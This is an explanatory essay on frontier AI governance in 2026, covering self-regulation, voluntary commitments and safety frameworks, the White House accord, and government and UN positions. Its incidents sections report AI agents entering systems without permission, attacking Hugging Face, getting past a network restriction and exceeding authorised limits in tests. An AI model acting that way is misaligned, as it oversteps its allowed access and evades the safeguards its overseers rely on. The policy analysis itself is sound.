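Judging by the American and British polls on trust in AI companies, Amodei's view that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone is also common outside the industry. Under self-regulation, a company writes its own rules and can change them without anyone's permission. A treaty or an international inspectorate would take years to negotiate. Until one exists, frontier developers are bound mostly by their own rules and a few national and state laws.

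### The argument against self-regulation

Sceptics argue that a company that holds back bears the lost sales and lost ground alone, while everyone shares the benefit, including rivals that did not hold back. They also argue that the company decides for itself whether it has kept its rules, and can rewrite them when they become expensive.

An example with invented numbers shows how the first two parts combine. Suppose that delaying a model by three months would cost its developer $3 billion and prevent $20 billion of expected harm to the world. The delay would be worthwhile overall. But if the developer would pay for only 5% of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, it would spend $3 billion to save $1 billion. It would have to bear more than 15% of the harm before the delay paid off. If a rival were about to release a similar model that would cause half the harm anyway, that threshold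 would rise to 30%. Managers could therefore decide against the delay without being greedy or careless. Stricter liability would change the calculation, and so would an agreement that also delayed the rival.

In May 2024, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley argued in *The Economist* that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and they called on governments to regulate. Both had sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and both left after he returned a few days later. They had lost a fight with Altman, so they were hardly neutral, and one company's crisis cannot show that every board would give way. But OpenAI is a better test than an ordinary company would be, because it had designed its structure to resist commercial pressure and its board had a duty to put the company's mission before profit.

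Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told the Los Angeles Times that AI was the only American industry making powerful technology that was "completely unregulated". He thought this put companies in a race to the bottom. "Completely" is too strong now that California can fine a large developer that violates its own published safety framework, though the maximum fine of $1 million is small for a company with billions in revenue.

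### Private inspectors with a public licence

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) agrees that frontier developers need outside scrutiny but doubts that a single government regulator could adapt quickly enough. Ball, who later joined OpenAI, wants a government commission to license several private bodies, each with its own safety and security standards. A developer could choose one of them and submit to a yearly audit. In return, nobody could sue it for harm that its customers caused by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

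Competition between inspectors could keep costs down and let them try different methods, including using AI to monitor AI. Ball also argues that a third party could help companies share safety research that antitrust law might stop them from sharing directly. But developers might all choose the most lenient inspector. To prevent this, the commission could revoke a negligent inspector's licence, and every company that inspector had certified would immediately lose its protection. Careful companies would therefore have a reason to avoid inspectors that also certified reckless companies.

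This would fix one of the four problems, since a company would no longer judge its own compliance, but it would help less with the others. A developer could opt out when the rules became expensive. In the example above, the protection would also remove the company's liability for its share of the harm from customer misuse, so the inspector's standards would have to replace fear of lawsuits as the incentive to prevent it. If those standards were weak, the public could end up worse off. The commission might also hesitate to punish one inspector if that exposed half the industry to lawsuits, and Ball himself calls the penalty a blunt instrument.

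His proposal keeps companies liable for what their systems do. If a model escaped from a test and started defrauding people, for example, he thinks the developer could and likely should face liability. In a similar case since then, a legal nonprofit in California sued OpenAI in September 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, according to the magazine Nautilus.

Ball currently sees no path to a global regulator. He thinks the United States should develop working practices at home that other countries could adopt later, and that private inspectors could cross borders more easily than governments can. Allies might plausibly accept such inspectors, but China seems less likely to accept an audit from a body that the US government had licensed, so his plan would probably do little about the race between the two countries.

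### What happened to the promises of 2023

Researchers can check part of the sceptics' case by comparing companies' promises with their actions. Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. These included red-teaming their models, protecting model weights from theft, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and publishing reports on what their models can do.

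Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company using evidence it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled their disagreements. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%.

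Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The paper's abstract gives an average score of 17% for this commitment, but its results section gives 23%. The difference comes from Palantir, which gets zero in one part of the paper and full marks in another. Either way, at least ten of the sixteen companies had published nothing that earned a point.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in detail. Some high scores are misleading too. Half the companies made no models that generate audio or images but could still pass the four indicators on labelling such content, which were worth 13 percentage points. Wang and colleagues also had to interpret vague wording. They gave Meta credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups,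 although encryption on its platforms hides some abuse from detection.

The audit also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earliest signatories were already doing more of what the White House asked for, in which case the promises partly described existing practice.

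Researchers from Brown, Harvard and Stanford consider it a design flaw that the White House set up no way to monitor the companies' commitments.

### Safety frameworks after Seoul

In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a framework explaining how it would test for severe risks and what it would do if it found them. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in February 2025.

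That month The Midas Project (2025), an American group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. This is a strict test, because a company whose decent framework lacked one element would fail along with one that published nothing. By August 2025 four more companies had signed, and twelve of the twenty had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

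*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria are deliberately ambitious for a young industry. But a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have done much better by adopting practices that other companies already use.

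The frameworks often say that a company "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, without saying who would decide. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors.

xAI's framework is a good example of the fourth part of the sceptics' argument. Its draft had set specific limits on what a model could do before extra safeguards applied. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose results on tests of hacking ability exceeded those limits. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained them.

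Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that had helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third in their ranking. They disclose this connection and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check for favouritism. A more basic limit is that they graded documents, so a company would score well for detailed promises even if it ignored them, and badly for a thin framework even if its engineers were careful.

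California's fines could make that difference matter more. They give developers a reason to keep their promises but also to make fewer of them. A regulator could avoid this by setting minimum requirements for what every framework must cover.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute's staff collected public evidence and survey answers from nine companies up to 3 June 2026, covering 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

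Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+. The companies did worst on "existential safety", their plans for controlling AI that might threaten humanity. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary.

The institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, so it is not neutral. Of the seven experts, Stuart Russell signed its October 2025 statement, and Sneha Revanur runs Encode, the group that accuses OpenAI of intimidation. The individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether one harsh reviewer lowered an average. The index also counts OpenAI's calls for global institutions as a constructive step on existential safety, although such calls don't make any model safer. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the grades don't certify how safely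 a model behaves in use.

The table shows the three assessments side by side. The percentages in different columns measure different things, so only the order of companies within a column is worth comparing.

| Company | White House commitments, evidence to end of 2024 | Safety framework, 2025 | Overall grade, evidence to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
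| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | None published | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI lead in all three assessments. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three reward companies for publishing information and none measured how much harm a company's models had caused.

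The index scores also can't show that regulation would have produced better results. Mistral, which is based in France and subject to the EU's tough AI Act, came last. It may have less to do than OpenAI if its models are less capable, but the Act has not been enough to make it publish a framework.

### Anthropic's changed pledge

The framework that earned Anthropic first place in the SaferAI ranking included a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic replaced that framework in February 2026, and Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

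A reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful company stops, a careless one may build the dangerous system first, so stopping may achieve little.

Even if every developer adopted the new condition, it would require at most one developer to pause at any time, because only one company can be well ahead of all the others. In a close race, none would have to pause. The campaigners who marched in July asked for a different condition, under which each company would pause if all the others credibly did. That condition could bind every company, but only if someone could verify that the others had paused.

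The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the findings to suggest that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. Russell went further and said that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, because a policy that permits a company to continue without adequate safeguards, though worrying, isn't a plan to release something the company knows to be unsafe.

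The same companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, also used to forbid military uses of their models, but all four gradually reversed those policies between 2024 and 2026. Whatever one thinks of defence contracts, this is another case of companies changing a rule once it kept them from selling to a large customer.

### Incidents and pauses in 2026

AI agents entered systems without permission in OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had also entered three organisations' systems without permission, during tests it had set up incorrectly. Nautilus reported that by the end of September, AI companies and outside researchers were investigating thousands of problematic incidents.

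Both companies then held back some of their work.

| When it became public | Company | What it held back | What had happened before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models, for two weeks; its largest planned training run of one kind stayed on hold until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability, and its riskier training exercises for several weeks | Its models had entered real organisations' systems |
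| Late September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | An agent in training had got past a restriction on its network access |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra | According to the Wall Street Journal, the model had not reliably kept within its authorised limits in internal tests |

People who trust the companies can argue that a responsible company can stop when it has a good reason. OpenAI paused training more than once, even though no law required it to, pausing delayed valuable products, and its rivals were free to continue. The companies also disclosed the incidents without being legally required to, which gave their critics most of the evidence they now use.

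Sceptics reply that the first three pauses came only after a company's agents had already gone where they should not have. In each case the company decided what to pause, for how long and what counted as fixed. Outsiders could not order it to continue the pause and had little means of confirming that training had stopped. Jeff Ladish, an AI safety advocate, concluded in a post quoted by Nautilus that "self-regulation isn't working".

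The shelved release is the best evidence that companies can regulate themselves, because the reported reason was a worrying test result, not an attack that had already happened. But it came after a summer of incidents, when journalists and politicians were watching OpenAI closely, and a company might behave differently after a quiet year. We can't tell from a handful of cases, especially since the public record leaves out dangerous projects that companies cancelled before anyone heard of them and bad test results that they hid.

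The events also fit the sceptics' argument about incentives quite well. After a public disaster, customers, courts and legislators pay attention, so a company bears a larger share of the harm it causes and gains more from restraint. This would explain why companies pause after incidents without assuming that anyone is insincere, and it suggests that their restraint may fade as attention does.

### The White House accord

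On 29 September 2026, a day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, President Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page agreement at the White House. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Its full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: A Joint Commitment on Frontier SI Responsibilities", according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*.

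The accord starts from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Its signatories also agree to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length.

| Clause | What each company promises | What the company can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal controls | To monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that they do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways | Which tests to run, and which results are bad enough to stop work |
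| 2. Internal team | To empower a team that ensures the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Whether the team can block a release |
| 3. Outside audit | To work with an independent auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work | Whom to hire, how much to show them and whether to publish what they find |
| 4. Board committee | To appoint an independent committee of directors that receives the reports and ensures that problems are fixed | Who counts as independent |

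The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method.

The second half of the first clause is the most specific promise in the document, and it directly addresses what went wrong over the summer. The second and fourth clauses would also fill gaps. Most of the frameworks SaferAI scored did not mention internal auditors. xAI would need to improve the most, since the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. If Musk keeps the agreement, it could change xAI more than it changes Anthropic.

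The AI Responsibility Accord sets no penalty for breaking its pledge and names no official who could impose one. The text says only that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump called the pledge "morally binding" and told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, contrasts the accord with Trump's June order, which set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before their release.

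### Critics and signatories

Nautilus reports objections to the accord from three critics. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, read it as the signatories agreeing not to be regulated or give the public a voice, then asking to be trusted. He also noted that it omits pacing, which several of them had endorsed about two weeks earlier. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, told the BBC that the accord was "deeply unimpressive" because it lets companies define safety for themselves and sets no consequences for breaking it. Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI governance and privacy, objected that it does not define terms such as "alignment" and "robust internal controls" or provide a way to measure them.

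Jarovsky's objection is the most damaging. If a company decides what counts as robust controls, even an honest auditor can only confirm that the company meets its own standard, and the public learns very little. Marcus overstates his first point, because the accord leaves room for later laws and Amodei kept asking for binding legislation after he signed it. But politicians who would prefer not to regulate can now say that the companies have already agreed to regulate themselves.

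Zuckerberg gave the fullest defence of self-regulation. In a post reproduced by The Western Journal, he said the leaders of every major American lab had committed to internal controls and several layers of audit. He called this a significant step that should give people more confidence that the technology will work as intended. The document adds that the companies are committed to these steps whether or not the law requires them. One could also argue in the companies' favour that a shared minimum standard makes each of them a little less afraid that being careful will put it behind its competitors.

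That last argument would be stronger if the minimum were the same for everyone. Each company could meet the accord with a different standard, and the company with the cheapest standard would have the advantage. The accord also covers only American companies, so it does not address the fear of Chinese competition that executives often give as a reason for not slowing down.

The audit of the 2023 commitments gives some idea of what to expect, since five of the six companies, all except xAI, signed those too. All five earned credit for testing their models internally and letting outsiders test them, so voluntary promises can have some value. But only Anthropic and OpenAI had covered every risk on the White House's list. Wang and colleagues asked for future commitments to be precise, suited to the kind of company and open to public checking. The accord does badly on all three. Its terms are the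 same for Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, as for OpenAI, and under its four clauses the auditors' reports go to the company's own directors and need not be published.

### What has happened since

The accord had no deadlines for two months. Members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies on 3 December to set some, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance.

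These deadlines are an improvement because outsiders can at least see whether a company names an auditor on time. But they come from a White House statement of what the companies have agreed to do, and early December is too soon to judge whether any of them will do it. The companies are also due to name auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the first auditors may have to start work before the company has settled what they should check.

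## What governments and the United Nations have said and done

The White House accord commits six companies but no government. The evidence of what governments themselves would accept is scattered across speeches, communiqués and votes, and is easy to over-read. A government that warns about AI, votes for an expert panel or joins a dialogue has not thereby accepted a limit that other countries could enforce, which both a watchdog agency and a prohibition treaty would need. Governments have done a great deal of this warning, voting and talking since 2025, but none has yet accepted an international limit on how capable AI may become.

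### The American rejection of global governance

On 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science policy director, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* reports a change of tone from earlier American statements. Axios (2025) concluded that if an AI disaster happened, the United States might not be part of any global agreement on how to deal with it.

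American diplomats repeated the position a month later in the General Assembly's disarmament committee. In the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), they called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive" and said AI governance must respect national sovereignty. They also predicted AI would increase confidence in arms control agreements. The administration apparently thinks AI can help check compliance with treaties on other weapons but doesn't want a treaty on AI.

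Kratsios (2026) gave the fullest reasons for opposing central control of AI in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, delivered in New Delhi in February 2026. He argued that it would slow the adoption of AI, protect established companies and shut developing countries out. He also warned that governments could use safety as an excuse for "tyrannical control". Supporters of an international watchdog cite the IAEA as a success in controlling a dangerous technology, but Kratsios compared AI to nuclear power as a source of abundance that countries abandoned out of fear.

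Most of this concerns ordinary AI products, and local rules make sense for a program that reads X-rays or marks homework. Such rules would not contain an accident with a far more capable system, but Kratsios called risks of that kind speculative. He therefore disagrees with supporters of international oversight at least as much about how dangerous AI is as about who should govern it.

He also offered an alternative to global rules, in which the United States would help other countries buy American AI, using money from its development banks and technical volunteers from the Peace Corps. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that Trump's 2025 order on AI exports aims for worldwide adoption of American technology, standards and governance models. So Washington doesn't oppose international standards as such, but it would rather spread them through sales than negotiate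 them in a body where other countries have votes.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly decided in August 2025 to set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 members from universities, companies, governments and civil society, whose term runs from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. It publishes a yearly report that summarises existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and it has no power to inspect anything. The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting at which every member state can speak.

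The Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The American representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid.

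The General Assembly's vote on appointments to the panel is a limited measure of world opinion. The Assembly voted only because the United States asked it to, and it made other appointments the same afternoon without a vote. Of the UN's 193 members, 72 cast no vote at all. Ukraine abstained because it objected to an expert whom Russia had nominated, not because it doubted AI governance, and it had joined the European Union's statement welcoming the panel.

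The yes votes are also weak evidence of intent, since supporting a panel that summarises research commits a government to almost nothing. The American no vote is better evidence, because the United States chose to break with its allies over a body that could not have restricted it. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, as did Russia and China, which left the United States almost alone in opposing it.

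Some supporters had conditions. Britain asked the panel's members to agree on how they would handle evidence and disagreement, and to publish those procedures. China wanted the members to treat help for less advanced countries as a "core issue".

The Global Dialogue opened in New York in September 2025 and held its first full session in Geneva in July 2026, when the panel was due to present a preliminary report. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries taking part had never joined a discussion on AI before, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*. This is an achievement for a forum whose main advantage, Chesterman and Hall argued that week, is that every country has a seat. They also conceded that UN processes move slowly. Governments that attend want to be heard, but their attendance doesn't show what they would agree to.

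The Security Council could in principle do more, because its resolutions can bind states. At the meeting where Kratsios spoke, Yoshua Bengio told the members that countries that distrust each other would need technology to verify agreements on AI, as they had for nuclear weapons, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). But the Stimson Center found states divided over whether the Council should have a role in governing AI. At the end of 2025, Slovenia proposed a joint statement on AI, which the Stimson Center welcomed in *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. Of the other 14 Council members, only Denmark, Greece and one of the five permanent members, France, supported it.

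### China's proposed organisation

China presents itself as a supporter of global governance, in contrast to the United States, which refuses to support it. On 1 November 2025, President Xi Jinping promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in South Korea. He said it could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Reuters' *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025). Chinese officials suggested Shanghai for its headquarters.

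Trump had already flown home, so Xi was the center of attention at the APEC summit. The leaders who stayed adopted their own AI initiative, but *China's Xi in the limelight at Pacific summit* (Regan, 2025) notes that APEC's decisions are not binding.

The proposal endorses a process that China would host. In the remarks Reuters reported, Xi didn't say whether the organisation's rules would limit what Chinese companies could build, or whether foreigners could check compliance. A government can sincerely want a world organisation for sharing AI and still refuse to let inspectors into its data centres. China's vote for the UN panel doesn't show whether it would accept inspections either, since the panel has no inspectors.

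### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Kratsios had rejected control by international bodies, which did not rule out a deal between two governments. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for the two countries to discuss AI incidents, Axios reported. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune.

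The US government now uses "Super Intelligence" for AI in general, so the two names matter less than they seem to. The two countries had launched the dialogue by 11 November, judging by a headline in *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide on Major* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did issue a joint declaration in Shenzhen repeating that nobody can win a nuclear war, according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

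China's state news agency, Xinhua, said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This account covers more than warfare, but it describes a proposal by Xi, whereas Bessent described something both men had accepted.

An earlier understanding between the United States and China was better documented. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House put this in a statement and an official Chinese summary echoed it, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Neither country set up a way to check the other's compliance, but later governments could look up what had been said.

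Without a text, even the content of the 2026 understanding is unclear. Bessent first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but later in the interview he said that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first version would cover a single drone choosing a target, while the second would allow a general to order an attack and leave every later decision to machines. Requiring people to be "involved" is also a weak standard. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people.

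Trump's own statements on regulation that week were mixed. On 19 November he told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would "control or stifle" AI (News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements". After the summit he told a Fox News reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and at the White House he spoke of "joint guardrails" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026).

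These remarks can be reconciled if Trump objects to rules from a world body but not to rules that he and Xi settle between themselves. He may also have said what suited each audience. The remarks show that he is willing to discuss limits with China, but he named no rule in either setting, so it is largely unclear which limits he would accept.

The US government's actions at the same time are easier to interpret. On 15 November it signed a declaration with nine partners, including Britain, India and Japan, on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, according to ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The next day it further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres. Bessent said the understanding with Xi changed nothing about the race, and that the United States "must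 stay ahead". This approach resembles Amodei's combination of export controls and negotiation, and it gives China the same reason for suspicion.

### A Nordic call and a week at the UN

Governments that don't lead in AI have asked for more. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published a joint appeal. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) cites recent cases in which AI systems bypassed the safeguards on their tests. Its signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators access. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of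 Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

This is the closest a group of governments has come to endorsing a watchdog. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb also prefers something like the IAEA within the UN, but deliberately left its form open to avoid losing governments that distrust the UN, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). The organisers also chose not to ask for a pause or a slowdown.

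"Explore creating" commits signatories only to thinking about a process, so they could later reject every actual design. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the text sets no thresholds and creates no agency. Governments would have to negotiate both.

News reports often gave the number of signatories as 22 countries, but the announcement by the President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), gives 22 leaders from 20 countries. The numbers differ because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. The 20 countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, Britain or France. By late November the number of states had risen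 to 32, according to the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill.

Von der Leyen's signature shows the Commission's support but doesn't bind the EU's member states. Spain and the Netherlands signed at the launch, while Italy, Poland and France did not sign. The EU differs from the other supporters mainly in that it already has binding rules for companies that sell AI in Europe.

The appeal appeared at the start of the General Assembly's annual meeting of leaders. The same day, the UN's scientific panel published its first short paper, warning that current safeguards were "unravelling" after the attack on Hugging Face. Guterres then called for "responsible pacing" in his farewell address, and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 23 September, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clem Delangue briefed the Security Council. They asked for common testing standards and better disclosure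 of incidents, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's account of the week. Aguirre welcomed the speeches but wanted each country to license AI companies, hold executives criminally liable for serious harm and stop AI from improving itself.

Gill counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI that week, compared with three in 2017. The increase shows that heads of government now feel they should mention the subject. The count would also include leaders worried about jobs or fake videos, so it doesn't measure how many were thinking of superintelligence.

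### Macron's Paris Call

President Macron held his own meeting on 9 November, partly by video, with about fifty participants. They included the leaders of Britain, Canada, Japan, Finland, Norway and Sierra Leone, the US Treasury Secretary, and executives from seven AI companies. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Security, which ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes based on the French presidency's communiqué.

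The commitments are more concrete than those in the Nordic appeal. Governments, developers and researchers would build a common method for evaluating advanced models, covering cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear risks, and loss of control. They would publish the non-sensitive results in a shared public database. Developers promise to have a way of shutting their systems down and to make it easier for qualified outsiders to test them. Governments promise to provide confidential channels for whistleblowers and to clarify who is liable when an AI system causes large-scale harm across borders.

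The public database could be the most useful of these. Companies now publish test results in different formats, so outsiders struggle to compare them. A shared format would help even if no treaty followed, although companies would presumably have a say in what counts as sensitive.

The communiqué gives no timetable or penalties, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted. In a video message to a UN summit two weeks later, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, and argued that companies should have to accept the Call's principles before entering a market, according to dpa-AFX. If the EU did this, a company that refused would risk losing millions of European customers, a stronger incentive than anything in OpenAI's 2026 proposals. But France would need its EU partners to agree, and companies could accept principles much more easily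 than they could pass an inspection.

In Paris, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the country's AI Security Institute and said he would put AI at the front of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 includes both the United States and China, but its communiqués aren't binding. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer technical exchanges while stressing that countries could supervise models in different ways.

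The table sorts the main positions by how far each goes.

| Government | The worry | The process it supports | Binding international limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | "Some bad elements", in Trump's words | Talks with China; it voted against the UN panel | Rejects them from world bodies; Trump mentions "moderate" rules with China |
| China | AI must stay under human control | Its own world organisation, the UN panel, talks with the United States | None announced |
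| France | Real risks to collective security | The Paris Call | Macron would make the Call's principles a condition for selling AI |
| Britain | Risks, discussed together with benefits | The UN panel, the Paris meeting, the G20 | None announced |
| European Commission | Serious risks to safety and security | The Nordic appeal | None yet; the EU has its own AI law |
| Finland and Norway | Serious risks to safety and security | A possible new institution that can verify | Want mandatory testing, but no pause |

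### Bridgetown and what smaller states want

Guterres called for a risk framework at a special summit on AI safety that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown on 23 November. He wanted it "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. At the close of the summit, he asked only that member states begin discussing such a framework. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for each country to carry these out, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*.

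Gill had explained beforehand that countries would use the framework to build their own safety systems, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. It would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. The organisers planned no negotiated outcome and kept military uses off the agenda. The United States was to send a senior diplomat, and Gill expected Chinese experts to come.

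*UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*, an agency report reproduced by HeadTopics, calls international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" because the United States and China are competing for the lead. This is a fair judgement of binding rules, but less so of the framework, which asks so little of either country that both could accept it. The harder problem is that a framework loose enough for everyone to accept would leave each government to decide how independent its "independent oversight" is. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for the framework. He has said he will recommend that the next Secretary-General give AI close attention, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*.

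For many governments at Bridgetown, the most urgent risk was being unable to use advanced AI or defend themselves against it. Rich countries have about 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. An AI agent that escapes from a laboratory in California could therefore do more damage in a country with no lab and no incident response team. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN panel, added that models work worse and may be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in another language, and a safety test only in English would miss this.

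Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said small states often have no say in rules that affect them. When asked, she agreed that an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have an "off button" for foreign models in an emergency. A small country can write both requirements into its own law without waiting for the United States and China to agree, but a large company might find it cheaper to stop selling there than to comply. Companies would find it much harder to ignore several countries that set the same conditions together.

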